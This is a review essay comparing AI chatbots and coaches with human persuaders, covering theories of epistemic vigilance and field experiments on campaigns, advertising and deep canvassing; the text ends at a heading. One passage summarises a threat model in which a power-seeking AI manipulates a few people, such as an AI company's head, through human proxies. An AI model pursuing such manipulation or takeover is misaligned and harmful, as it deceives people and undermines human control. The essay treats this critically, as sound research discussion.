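# AI chatbots and coaches as persuaders, compared with human persuaders

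## The fear, the sceptical reply and how changes of view are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text and can converse on almost any subject. These models can argue with a person directly or advise a human who does the arguing. Some writers on the risks of AI fear that either arrangement could change minds far more than any human persuader can now. Others reply that human persuaders change very few minds, so there is little persuasive power for AI to amplify.

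Suppose a campaign wants to win over a woman of fifty who has opposed immigration all her adult life. A canvasser at her door gets perhaps ten minutes and usually doesn't change her mind. Would an hour with a chatbot do better? Would the canvasser do better with an AI system suggesting each reply? Even if her answer to a survey question changed, we would still want to know whether the change lasted a year, whether she voted differently, and how the campaign got her to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

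Persuasion here includes both honest argument and manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, points out that there may be no clear line between the two, since a persuader can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. People and AI systems told to change someone's opinion probably use both, and most experiments measure the total shift in opinion.

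### Chatbots and coaches

The fear of AI persuasion is older than ChatGPT. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) listed six kinds of technology that someone could use to move people towards a chosen belief, attitude or action. They range from the audience research that advertisers already do to drugs that make people suggestible. The two most relevant here are the chatbot and the coach.

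A persuasive chatbot talks directly to the person it is meant to persuade. Kokotajlo had in mind something like Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese companion chatbot. Millions of people would chat with it, and its owner would keep adjusting it so that they came back. The owner could later retrain it to convince them that, for example, a certain conspiracy theory is false or a certain government is good. Nobody would have to coax them into a conversation, because they would already be using the chatbot.

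A coach advises a human persuader, who does all the talking to the target. The persuader gives it the conversation so far and everything else they know about the target, and it suggests what to say next. Kokotajlo thought that a model too stupid to be good company might still make a good coach, since it would only have to predict reactions and propose lines. Its advantage over a human adviser would be having more data. An experienced canvasser remembers a few hundred conversations, whereas a coach could use millions of conversations with similar people to work out which opening tends to fluster them, and how often tactfully changing the subject then wins them over by the following week.

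Kokotajlo's expectations were still modest. He started from a forecast by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that people will one day be able to enter any conclusion and any audience and get back the most convincing arguments. He thought it unlikely that such tools would leave everybody effectively insane, a scenario Dai had also listed. He expected that progress would probably be gradual and slow, that defences would improve too, and that public reasoning would get worse without collapsing. He gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. But he worried that small gains might be enough. In his view, a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would already be a big deal, even though that could mean only thirteen requests in a hundred succeeding instead of ten.

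A later statement of the fear, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, also stops well short of predicting mind control. Its author expects a powerful AI to be able to convince most people of something slightly outside the normal range of opinion, for instance that a long-trusted adviser is secretly working against them, but not that one plus one makes three.

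### Three tests for a very persuasive machine

It is hard to check whether a system is "extremely persuasive" without criteria. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) sets out three tests. A system passes if it has the tested effect on about half of the people who try it.

The most demanding test is what she called highly competent persuasion. An ordinary person from an industrialised society is warned that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce realistic fake videos, and that it may be lying to them. They can then talk to it for as long as they like. The system passes if they come away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and would keep choosing it for the next few days unless another system convincingly talked them out of it.

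Barnes described two versions of moderately competent persuasion. One is a companion tailored to a single person, who can use it as much as they like. After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that whoever runs the companion chooses the opinions. The other is an assistant that is reliably right about daily matters the user can check, so the user comes to trust it over their friends on matters they cannot check. They rely on it to filter their information, including by summarizing the news, and find it hard to switch to another product.

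All three tests are about trust. None of them requires a single conversation to overturn a firm conviction for good. Barnes remarked that a persuader has no need to convince people permanently in one go, so long as they come back for more before the effect wears off. An experiment in which the effect of one chat fades within a month therefore leaves her companion and her assistant more or less untouched. (It does count against anyone who expects one chat to be enough.)

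She estimated a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion technology would be possible early enough to matter, and a 30% chance each for the companion and the assistant. She called these numbers "very made-up". "Early enough" meant at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning, because she expected several larger dangers than persuasion after that point. She also assumed that about $100 million would go specifically towards developing the technology, on top of general progress.

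### The sceptical reply is four claims

Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest version of the sceptical reply in *Don't Panic Yet*. They argue that people are not gullible and that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool. Spending on the 2024 American elections passed $15 billion, yet careful studies of political advertising keep finding small effects or none.

Sceptics argue that people who meet new information do shift towards it, but usually not by much, and that the shift rarely lasts. They also argue that a change on one point seldom spreads to anything the person cares about more. Simon and Altay give the example of fact-checking, where corrections reliably reduce false beliefs but hardly alter how people feel about a candidate or how they mean to vote. The sceptics' last claim is that most of the intended audience never takes in the message at all, because political messages compete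 for attention with entertainment and with one another, and people mostly choose sources they already trust.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and what a machine could add depends on which one explains why human persuaders fail. If canvassers fail mainly because people shut the door, their poor record is no guide to what an assistant could do when the same people consult it every morning. If they fail because argument does not change a view bound up with someone's friends and church, a machine with better arguments may fail in the same way. "There is little to amplify" combines these claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

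The sceptics' claim about the size of the effect has held up least well. In 2025 Simon and Altay could fairly write that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found what their title states, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The claim about depth has held up better. When one of the two sceptics restated the case in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he granted that chatbots persuade but emphasised deeply held political beliefs, which remain hard to change.

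### Deep change and sustained change

A deep change alters a view that the person held firmly or that was central to them, and it carries over to related views or to action. A sustained change is one that researchers can still measure months later, after ordinary life and opposing messages could have undone it. A change can have either property without the other.

Someone who has never thought about daylight saving time might read an article, decide the clocks should not change, and give the same answer when a pollster asks him two years later. That change is sustained but trivial, because he had no earlier view to give up and the new one affects nothing else he thinks or does.

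Religious recruitment can produce the opposite, a deep change that does not last. In the 1970s newspapers and anxious parents believed that the Unification Church, a new religion founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, was brainwashing the young. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes tracking over a thousand people who had agreed to attend the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Yet joining could be a very deep change, since it could mean giving up a career to sell flowers in the street, taking Moon for the Messiah and being ready to marry a stranger. Eighteen months of membership would still count as a sustained change on the definition above, so a clearer example of a deep but brief change is a recruit who gives up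 everything and returns home within a few weeks.

### From a conversation to a number

Barker's guests had agreed to spend days with a religious movement, which most people would not do, and some may already have been looking for a religion. The share who joined, one in ten, is therefore a poor measure of the workshop's effect. To measure that effect, researchers need a control group of similar people who do not receive the persuasion.

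The explanations that follow use an invented example, in which a town is to vote on a new tram line. A campaign picks 2,000 residents and randomly assigns them to two groups of 1,000. It invites one group to talk to a chatbot that argues for the tram, and the other, the control group, to talk to a chatbot about recipes. The recipe chat is a placebo, which gives people the same experience without the argument. Because the assignment is random, the groups should on average differ only in which invitation they receive. Of the 1,000 people invited to the tram chat, 400 accept and 600 ignore the invitation. All 2,000 residents answer a survey that day and again three months later.

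| | Control group | Tram invitation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, same day | 500 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 | 4 pp |
| Average rating of the tram (0 to 100), same day | 50 | 52 | 2 points |
| Supporters, three months later | 520 of 1,000 | 530 of 1,000 | 1 pp |

On the first day support is 54% in one group and 50% in the other, a difference of 4 percentage points (pp). This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone the campaign invited, including the 600 who never opened the chat. If an ignored invitation changes nobody's mind, all 40 extra supporters come from the 400 who talked, and among those the effect is 40 in 400, or 10 pp. The two figures fit together like this:

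effect on everyone invited = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

4 pp = 0.4 × 10 pp

Persuasion has two steps, usually called receiving and accepting: a person has to encounter a message before it can change their view. The distinction goes back to the political scientist John Zaller, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied it to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar to anyone who would talk to their bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two statements to the bot. The researchers assumed that the conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on those 73, in which case the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 percentage points.

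The same arithmetic explains why results differ so much between kinds of study. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to sit through a message or a conversation, so nearly everyone receives it and the result mostly measures whether they accept it. A field experiment takes place where the persuasion would normally happen, and its intent-to-treat effect includes people who paid no attention. There is no fixed ratio for converting one effect into the other. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

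The middle row of the table measures attitude, how far a person favours or opposes something, on a rating scale. Reports often call both its 2 points and the 4 pp above them "percentage points", but they are different quantities. A resident who goes from 20 to 45 moves 25 points without becoming a supporter, while one who goes from 49 to 51 moves only 2 points and becomes one. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If ratings of the tram have a standard deviation of 25 points, the invitation had an effect of 2/25, or 0.08 SD. Among the people who talked, the shift was 5 points, or 0.2 SD.

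At the three-month survey, the group with the tram invitation has 530 supporters, down from 540. But the control group has meanwhile risen to 520, perhaps because petrol became more expensive, so only 1 pp of the original 4 pp difference between the groups is left. The retention share, the part of the immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up, is therefore 25%, even though the invited group lost only ten supporters.

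Even the retention share depends on how views are measured. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised the share of people who would let undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Roughly a month later, about 5 percentage points remained, a retention share of about 40%. For the same people and conversations, the effect on an average of three related questions with five-point scales fell from 0.36 points to 0.21, a retention share nearer 57%.

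Depth is the hardest of the four to measure. The average gain of 5 points among the 400 people who discussed the tram could mean that all of them warmed to it slightly, or that 40 of them moved by 50 points and the other 360 did not change. The church's workshops would look weak in such an average, since fewer than one guest in twenty could still have been a member after two years. Barnes adds that people profess some beliefs largely to show which group they belong to. Such beliefs are probably easier to change and matter less, because they do not guide what a person does. To find deep change, researchers therefore have to ask beforehand how firmly people hold the view. Afterwards they should ask related questions that the chatbot never raised, such as whether the town should take road space from cars, and, better still, count who turns up to vote.

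## Theoretical arguments about how far persuasion can go

Experiments can only test existing machines, so writers on both sides use theories about what limits human persuaders to argue about how persuasive later machines might be. One theory is that listeners evolved to be hard to fool, in which case a better persuader may meet the same resistance. Other theories are that human persuaders are limited by a shortage of attention, practice or time, and software could plausibly make up for some of these.

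### Why listeners might be hard to move

Barnes worried about AI persuasion, but she thought evolution limits how much and how deeply a single short conversation can change someone who has no reason to trust the speaker. If strangers could easily have talked our ancestors into acting differently on important matters, those strangers would have exploited them, and suggestible people would have left fewer descendants. Her argument has little bearing on long relationships.

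The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends a broader version in his book *Not Born Yesterday* and explains it to Rob Wiblin in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. He argues that communication between animals lasts only if both sides benefit on average. Senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop sending, and receivers who were mostly worse off for listening would evolve to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. Even a gazelle can communicate with the wild dogs that hunt it. A fit gazelle jumps on the spot, and the dogs can believe the signal because a sick or injured gazelle couldn't do it. Since humans rely on what others tell them for nearly everything, listening must have benefited them. Mercier concludes that people are good at telling which messages to accept.

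In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Mercier prefers the name "open vigilance" because he thinks the mechanisms exist to let people accept more of what others tell them. Humans could safely listen to others because they could check what they heard. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust each other, usually ignore a person who points to where something is.

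But the theory of epistemic vigilance also allows good arguments to change minds. When experimenters give people a trick question in logic and then show them a clear argument for the right answer, most give up an answer they had felt sure of. So vigilance doesn't set a low limit on how persuasive a machine can be if it finds better arguments, at least where good arguments exist. Where they don't, a language model can still choose its facts selectively, as Simon and Altay acknowledge in *Don't Panic Yet*, and a listener who checks each fact won't learn what the model left out.

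What keeps speakers honest also matters. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian holds that most testimony is reliable because speakers are mostly honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes little. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that this honesty is largely an effect of the vigilance. If Michaelian is right, people may have had little practice in resisting a speaker with nothing to lose. Sperber's view implies that people are better prepared, but their vigilance may still depend partly on liars facing consequences. A neighbour who lies may lose friends, but it is much less clear what consequences a chatbot would face for misleading a million people in separate conversations.

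Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book agrees that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Even if vigilance works well, evolution only requires that listening is beneficial on average. Someone who gains from ninety-five honest conversations can be fooled in five and still benefit overall.

If the theory is right, people should resist more once they know that a speaker wants to persuade them. Knowing that the speaker is a machine seems to make no difference. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot pose as a human with some participants and identify itself as an AI with others, and the estimated difference in effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. Knowing its purpose may matter more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that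 someone can prompt a language model to manipulate people. In a second study, some participants were also told which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. The short warning helped, which supports Mercier's theory but also suggests that people had not been fully on their guard before.

Much as Barnes does, Mercier distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do (which he calls intuitive) from beliefs they can profess without acting on them (reflective). His example of vaccination shows how a persuader could win an argument without changing what people do. A few per cent of people in nearly every society firmly oppose vaccines and many more hesitate, but their reasons vary from place to place. Some fear autism, others sterility, and opponents of the early smallpox vaccine feared that it would turn people into cows. Mercier infers that people first feel uneasy about injecting something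 related to a disease into a healthy baby, then adopt whatever justification is circulating. A chatbot that refutes the claim about autism might therefore leave a parent just as reluctant to vaccinate. A randomised trial could test this by comparing vaccination records afterwards.

### Attention and rival persuaders

Simon and Altay argue that attention is the "main bottleneck", since people have limited time. A hundredfold increase in messages therefore needn't mean that people take in many more. This argument is about reach, so it could hold even if machines were superb at persuading whoever listened.

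Chen and colleagues found that getting people's attention cost far more than running the model. In one trial they spent $199.74 on advertisements to get 55 conversations, or about $3.63 each, while running the model cost about five cents per conversation. They estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect outside the survey while the video would keep only 1%, the lowest guess of their twelve experts. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They also estimated that showing the chatbot advertisement to 130 million American adults would win only about 57,000 votes.

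The owner of a popular assistant already has the attention that a campaign has to buy. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and the number has grown since. Simon and Altay answer that no AI company had announced plans to let political parties put targeted messages into its answers, and that users and regulators would object. They can't rule out that a company would do it for its own reasons, but they expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts. How far an owner can go therefore depends on how much steering users will tolerate or fail to notice. It would help to know how often people raise political or moral questions with an assistant in ordinary use, and whether slanted answers change their views.

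Even a persuader who reaches everyone may face a rival with equally good tools. Kokotajlo thought the two could cancel out in principle, but expected some ideologies to get better tools than others. Even with equal tools, they cancel out only if their reach is also about equal. In the invented tram vote, each side might have a chatbot that shifts the people it talks to by 10 pp. If the supporters' chatbot reaches 40% of the town and the opponents' reaches 20%, and the effects simply add up, the tram gains 4 pp and loses 2, for a net gain of 2 pp. If a better model then doubles the effect of a conversation for both sides, the net gain doubles too, to 4 pp. When reach is unequal, better persuasion on both sides therefore favours whoever already had the larger audience.

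Chatbots can also persuade many people without changing the average opinion. If each chatbot talks only to people who already lean its way, the town may split into two firmer camps while overall support stays at 50%. Barnes feared a similar split on a larger scale, with people avoiding any AI that did not share their ideology, and keeping their children away from it, in case it manipulated them. They would then never hear the opposing messages that normally weaken persuasion, so its effects would last longer. Censorship could have the same result, and one reader of her essay imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper.

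Researchers could test whether the effects of two opposing chatbots cancel out by having people talk to both in random order, then repeating the study with people free to choose which one they talk to. If the effects cancel out only in the first version, competition between chatbots would be weak protection against persuasion in ordinary life.

### More practice and more time

Kokotajlo's hopes for the coach rested on a more general claim that there is "lots of room for growth" in persuasion. He compared some strategies to a complex engine design because they work only after extensive refinement. Human persuaders lack the time or data for that much refinement, so these strategies may still be unused.

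Suppose a new opening line raises the share of people who agree to a request from 10% to 11%. Distinguishing this gain from chance by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement) takes about 15,000 conversations with the new line and 15,000 with the old one. A canvasser who has twenty conversations a day would need four years to collect that many, while a chatbot that has a million a day would need less than an hour. If the line works only on an identifiable 1% of people, the chatbot would need three days and the canvasser about four centuries.

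Kokotajlo also thought that the speed of this feedback would weaken people's defences. He argued that the public has become wary of older propaganda, whose makers learned slowly from late and unreliable signals, whereas software could keep adjusting to the whole population. However, running more conversations at once doesn't make long-term results arrive sooner. A system can measure within an hour which message wins immediate agreement, but measuring which one still has an effect after a year takes a year, by which time the issue may have changed. So room for growth is mainly an argument for larger immediate effects, and a much weaker one for longer-lasting effects.

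It's also uncertain whether the unused strategies exist. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, pointed out that persuasiveness has long helped humans reproduce. Evolution may therefore have brought us closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, which our ancestors hardly needed. The finding by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that AI beats expert persuaders in text conversations counts against a ceiling at the level of the best humans, but it doesn't show that AI has found Kokotajlo's finely tuned tactics. In Transformer, Simon described research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which chatbots persuaded mainly by including a lot of information in their arguments, and personalising the arguments helped only a little. If Kokotajlo is right, personalisation should help more as systems learn from more conversations.

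Barnes put more weight on the time a persuader spends with someone. She thought that friends and partners probably influence people far more than any campaign does, although good data are hard to get, and that a campaign can't give every voter a friend. An AI companion could spend hours a week with each voter. Even if it were no more persuasive per hour than a human, it might have much more influence overall, because it could return to a subject whenever it became relevant to the person's life. Her argument is therefore mainly about how long a change lasts and how deep it goes.

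Simon and Altay reply by looking at married and other long-term couples, who spend more time together than almost anyone. They find little evidence that people change their politics to match a partner's. Mostly, people choose partners who already agree with them, and when couples do grow slightly more alike, the cause may be a shared income, a house or children. Simon and Altay therefore doubt that a chatbot companion would change its user's politics. They think it is more likely to drift towards the user's opinions and so reinforce them.

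This seems to me the best objection to Barnes, but it doesn't settle the matter. Couples who agreed from the start have little left to change, so studies of them could easily miss influence. Most spouses also don't spend years trying to convert their partners to opinions somebody else has chosen, as an AI companion might. On the other hand, users can drop a companion whose politics annoy them, just as people avoid such partners. Couples who disagreed when they met would be a better comparison. Better still, researchers could randomly assign people companions with opposite views for six months, then ask about related subjects the companions had never raised.

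### Dangers that need no superhuman skill

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna doubts that AI will ever be far more persuasive than people, for much the same reasons as Mercier, but still worries about AI persuasion. An AI system can already argue about as well as a person. Once it exists, producing more arguments costs almost nothing, but only a few companies have the money and skill to build one. Those companies could come to supply most of the arguments that the public uses to think about an issue. McKenna deliberately considers a favourable case, in which the arguments are genuine and the company likes their conclusions. The harm would come from people hearing far more arguments for one side than for the other. Someone who hears forty decent arguments for a proposed tram and two against it may reasonably decide to support it, even if there are just as many decent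 arguments against it.

The argument depends on reaching many people, which is difficult because attention is limited. Simon and Altay observe that the internet is already full of material that hardly anyone reads. I also think McKenna moves too quickly from who can build these systems to who can use them. McKenna notes that ChatGPT will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on what the user asks for. If so, a few companies can supply both sides of a debate, and the debate becomes less balanced only if they steer the answers or their systems happen to favour the same points. Researchers could check whether this is happening by asking people each year for the reasons behind their views and seeing whether the range of reasons narrows most among heavy chatbot users.

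*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is about an AI that seeks power for itself and needs to persuade only a few people. A friend had told the author that society is hard to take over because people, unlike software, notice a new trick and push back. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte managed it, and that an AI could do the same through human proxies, backing many ambitious people at once and dropping those who made no progress. A quicker route would be to win over the head of an AI company, who probably already expects AI to turn out well and controls models that write code for much of the world. Either way, the plan needs a large, deep and lasting change in a handful of people, so the average effect on the public would hardly matter.

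Backing many candidates is meant to answer the objection that successful dictators were lucky and that we don't hear about the many others who failed. If each of a hundred candidates had a 2% chance and their fortunes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But their fortunes would not be independent, because they would compete for the same few positions and the exposure of one would put everybody on guard against the rest.

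The author cites "AI psychosis", in which users have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence, as evidence that AI can already capture people, but grants that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. Chief executives also have boards, advisers and rivals to argue with them. No one can run a randomised trial on heads of government, but researchers could test whether chatbots persuade senior officials as much as other people, and whether a meeting with colleagues undoes the effect.

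In Transformer, Simon accepts the sceptics' claims about reach and depth in campaigns, and expects AI's effect on elections to stay small. He worries instead that careless use of AI by governments and news media could cause a slow, lasting loss of trust in them that nobody intended, even if no chatbot ever changed a vote. Trust in these institutions is already low or falling in many countries, and people generally expect AI to make them worse.

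His earlier paper with Altay, *Don't Panic Yet*, offers a good reply. It argues that trust in news depends on many things that AI does not affect, that mainstream outlets had so far used AI with restraint, and that people may respond to doubt by relying more on sources they already trust. Mercier said much the same when Wiblin suggested that a flood of convincing fakes might make people give up on forming opinions. He added that attempts to spread distrust work only where there is little trust to begin with. This is somewhat reassuring for a country with a trusted broadcaster, but Simon worries about countries where trust is already low. If town councils or newspapers adopt AI at different times, surveys before and after could show whether trust in them falls when they adopt it, and whether it falls most where it was already lowest.

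## Field experiments on campaigns, advertising and canvassing

Sceptics who say AI has little to amplify usually have election campaigns in mind. For about twenty years, American campaigns have let political scientists choose at random which voters to contact, so there is good evidence on the effects of leaflets, phone calls and visits. Most of that evidence supports the sceptics, but one kind of doorstep conversation has been much more effective than the rest.

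### Contact with voters before a general election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. They added nine studies of their own, run in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation tied to the American trade unions. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In the 40 earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a campaign gained the candidate an estimated 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points.

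Kalla and Broockman designed their own experiments so that a weak result could not be due to voters who never answered the door. They recruited voters by post for a series of online surveys that covered many subjects and did not mention canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters with either a political message or a placebo. Both scripts began identically, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had come to the door. Even among them, the average effect was −0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.02, in the experiments that measured candidate preference in the last two months before the 2016 election. These voters received the message but, on average, it did not persuade them, and an assistant that already has its users' attention could also fail to persuade them.

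The organisation behind the canvassing was capable of persuading voters. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points a week later. The estimated effect was still nine points in the last week of the campaign, but was by then too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Kalla and Broockman think the difference lies mainly in party labels. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose between them. In a general election, most voters can learn nearly everything they want to know from the label, and by autumn they have also heard whatever else they care to remember from the news. Ballot measures have no party labels, and the average effect of contact there was 3.2 points. Effects on turnout also seem to depend on how prominent the election is. *A meta-analysis of voter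 mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which reanalyzes 240 field experiments, reports that efforts to get people to vote have effects 33% to 76% weaker in prominent elections than in quieter ones.

Canvassing can fail even without a party label. In *Pounding the Pavement*, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) studied canvassers who argued against campaign finance reform. They found that the visits may have strengthened voters' support for reform, and that they made people care more about the issue in both the short and the long term.

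Campaigns can also persuade voters if they contact them early, but the effect fades. Kalla and Broockman found four studies, two of them their own, that followed the same voters from an early contact to a date nearer the election. Three also tested the same method late in the campaign. The effects below are in percentage points, and only those in the first column of figures were statistically distinguishable from zero.

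| Campaign | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, later survey | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements for Rick Perry, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing in the 2016 Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a 2015 Washington state special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The Perry advertisements produced a gain of more than five points, but the effect disappeared within a week. A researcher who had surveyed voters only once, right after the broadcast, might have overestimated how much television advertising affects elections.

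These zeros are unlikely to result from the two sides' campaigns cancelling out, as rival chatbots might. The researchers randomised individual voters, so an opposing campaign could have cancelled the effect only by finding out who was in the treatment group and targeting those people. However, each side's messages may give the control group the same information a little later, which would remove an early difference between the groups even if nobody forgot anything.

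The other exception Kalla and Broockman identified arises when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and campaigners do a great deal of research into individual voters. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and picked out those who shared its view. Many of them didn't realise that the sitting Republican senator often disagreed with them. The group sent them a mailer saying so, which moved the vote by about 4 points. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and senators rarely hold positions that so many of their own supporters reject. Kalla and Broockman also warn that the handful of late successes could be statistical flukes.

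### Advertisements on television and social media

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a sample of Americans watched one or two current campaign advertisements, or a placebo about car insurance, and rated the candidates immediately afterward. They had no time to forget the message, so the design favored finding an effect.

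The advertisements moved the candidate's rating by an average of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1% of the scale's range. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted about YouTube gave a median guess that 14% of the effect would persist outside the survey. If the same were true here, an advertisement would win about one viewer in a thousand.

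Coppock and colleagues found little evidence for a common explanation of such small averages, that an advertisement works very well on some people and badly on others. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded to a similar degree. The largest weekly estimate in the intended direction was 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*, but with samples of one or two thousand a week, a few results of that size can turn up by chance.

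Small differences between advertisements can still help a campaign that knows which one is best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analyses 146 experiments, with more than 500,000 respondents, that 51 American campaigns ran on 617 of their own advertisements in 2018 and 2020. It reports "small but meaningful variation" in how persuasive the advertisements were. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's idea that persuaders would improve with faster feedback, though picking the best of several ordinary advertisements seems to help only modestly.

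Both of these studies measure the effect of one or two advertisements, whereas voters in a real campaign see dozens. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a whole campaign. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with non-political ones. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

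Removing the political advertisements had no detectable effect on people's knowledge, political polarisation, turnout or opinion of Donald Trump. The data ruled out any effect on his favourability larger than 0.024 SD. However, campaigns made little use of the platforms to win over opponents. Most presidential advertisements went to people who already supported the party. Of those seen by Facebook users, 46% asked for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. The experiment is therefore a good test of how campaigns used social media in 2020, but a much weaker test of what a determined persuader could achieve there.

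The result is also compatible with advertising being worth the money. Allcott and colleagues calculated that their data were consistent with a party gaining up to 30 net votes per additional $1,000 spent (a voter who switches sides counts as two). An earlier estimate for television was about six votes per $1,000. So advertising could have been good value even if its effect was too small for one of the largest experiments in the field to detect. In a smaller study, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements by voting precinct and measured actual vote shares. They too found only a small effect, after the advertisements had been shown more than 1.1 million times.

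A trial from the 2024 election shows the risk of relying on surveys alone. Several survey experiments had found that public information messages greatly increased trust in elections. But when Thad Kousser and colleagues tested such a campaign on conservative voters in Texas, it didn't raise their general confidence in elections or change their beliefs about how often non-citizens vote (Scimex, *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*). It may have raised trust in postal voting a little.

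### Deep canvassing

The main counterexample to all this followed a discredited study. In 2014 *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green in which a short doorstep conversation seemed to produce lasting support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it the next year, after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped to expose it. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Broockman and Kalla pointed out that the retraction left the idea unproven but did not disprove it. By then they had tested it themselves, with the same Los Angeles organisation that had done the original canvassing.

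Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgemental conversation built on listening and exchanging stories. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied a version aimed at reducing prejudice against transgender people in Miami, where the county had just banned discrimination against them. The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed a first survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing. Half were assigned to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. Of these, 501 came to the door and met one of 56 canvassers, some of whom were transgender.

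The conversations lasted about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion of the law and showed a video with arguments on both sides. The canvasser then asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with what transgender people go through. Finally, the voter said whether the conversation had changed their mind, and how.

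Voters who had this conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than voters in the recycling group. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups was still there three months later, and it appeared among both Republicans and Democrats, and among people who were initially less accepting than average.

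The first two surveys, at three days and three weeks, found no difference between the groups in support for the anti-discrimination law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey on. They had recorded this reasoning beforehand. With the definition included, the treated group's support was 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both groups then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both, but the gap between them remained, and at three months it was 0.30 points. By then the advertisement no longer had any effect.

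This comes closer to a deep change than anything ordinary campaigns have achieved. The new attitude lasted, survived an opposing message and carried over to a related political question. But the participants were only those who had answered both a letter and the door, fewer than 1% of voters. The researchers also recorded what people said in surveys, which may differ from what they do.

#### Why it might work

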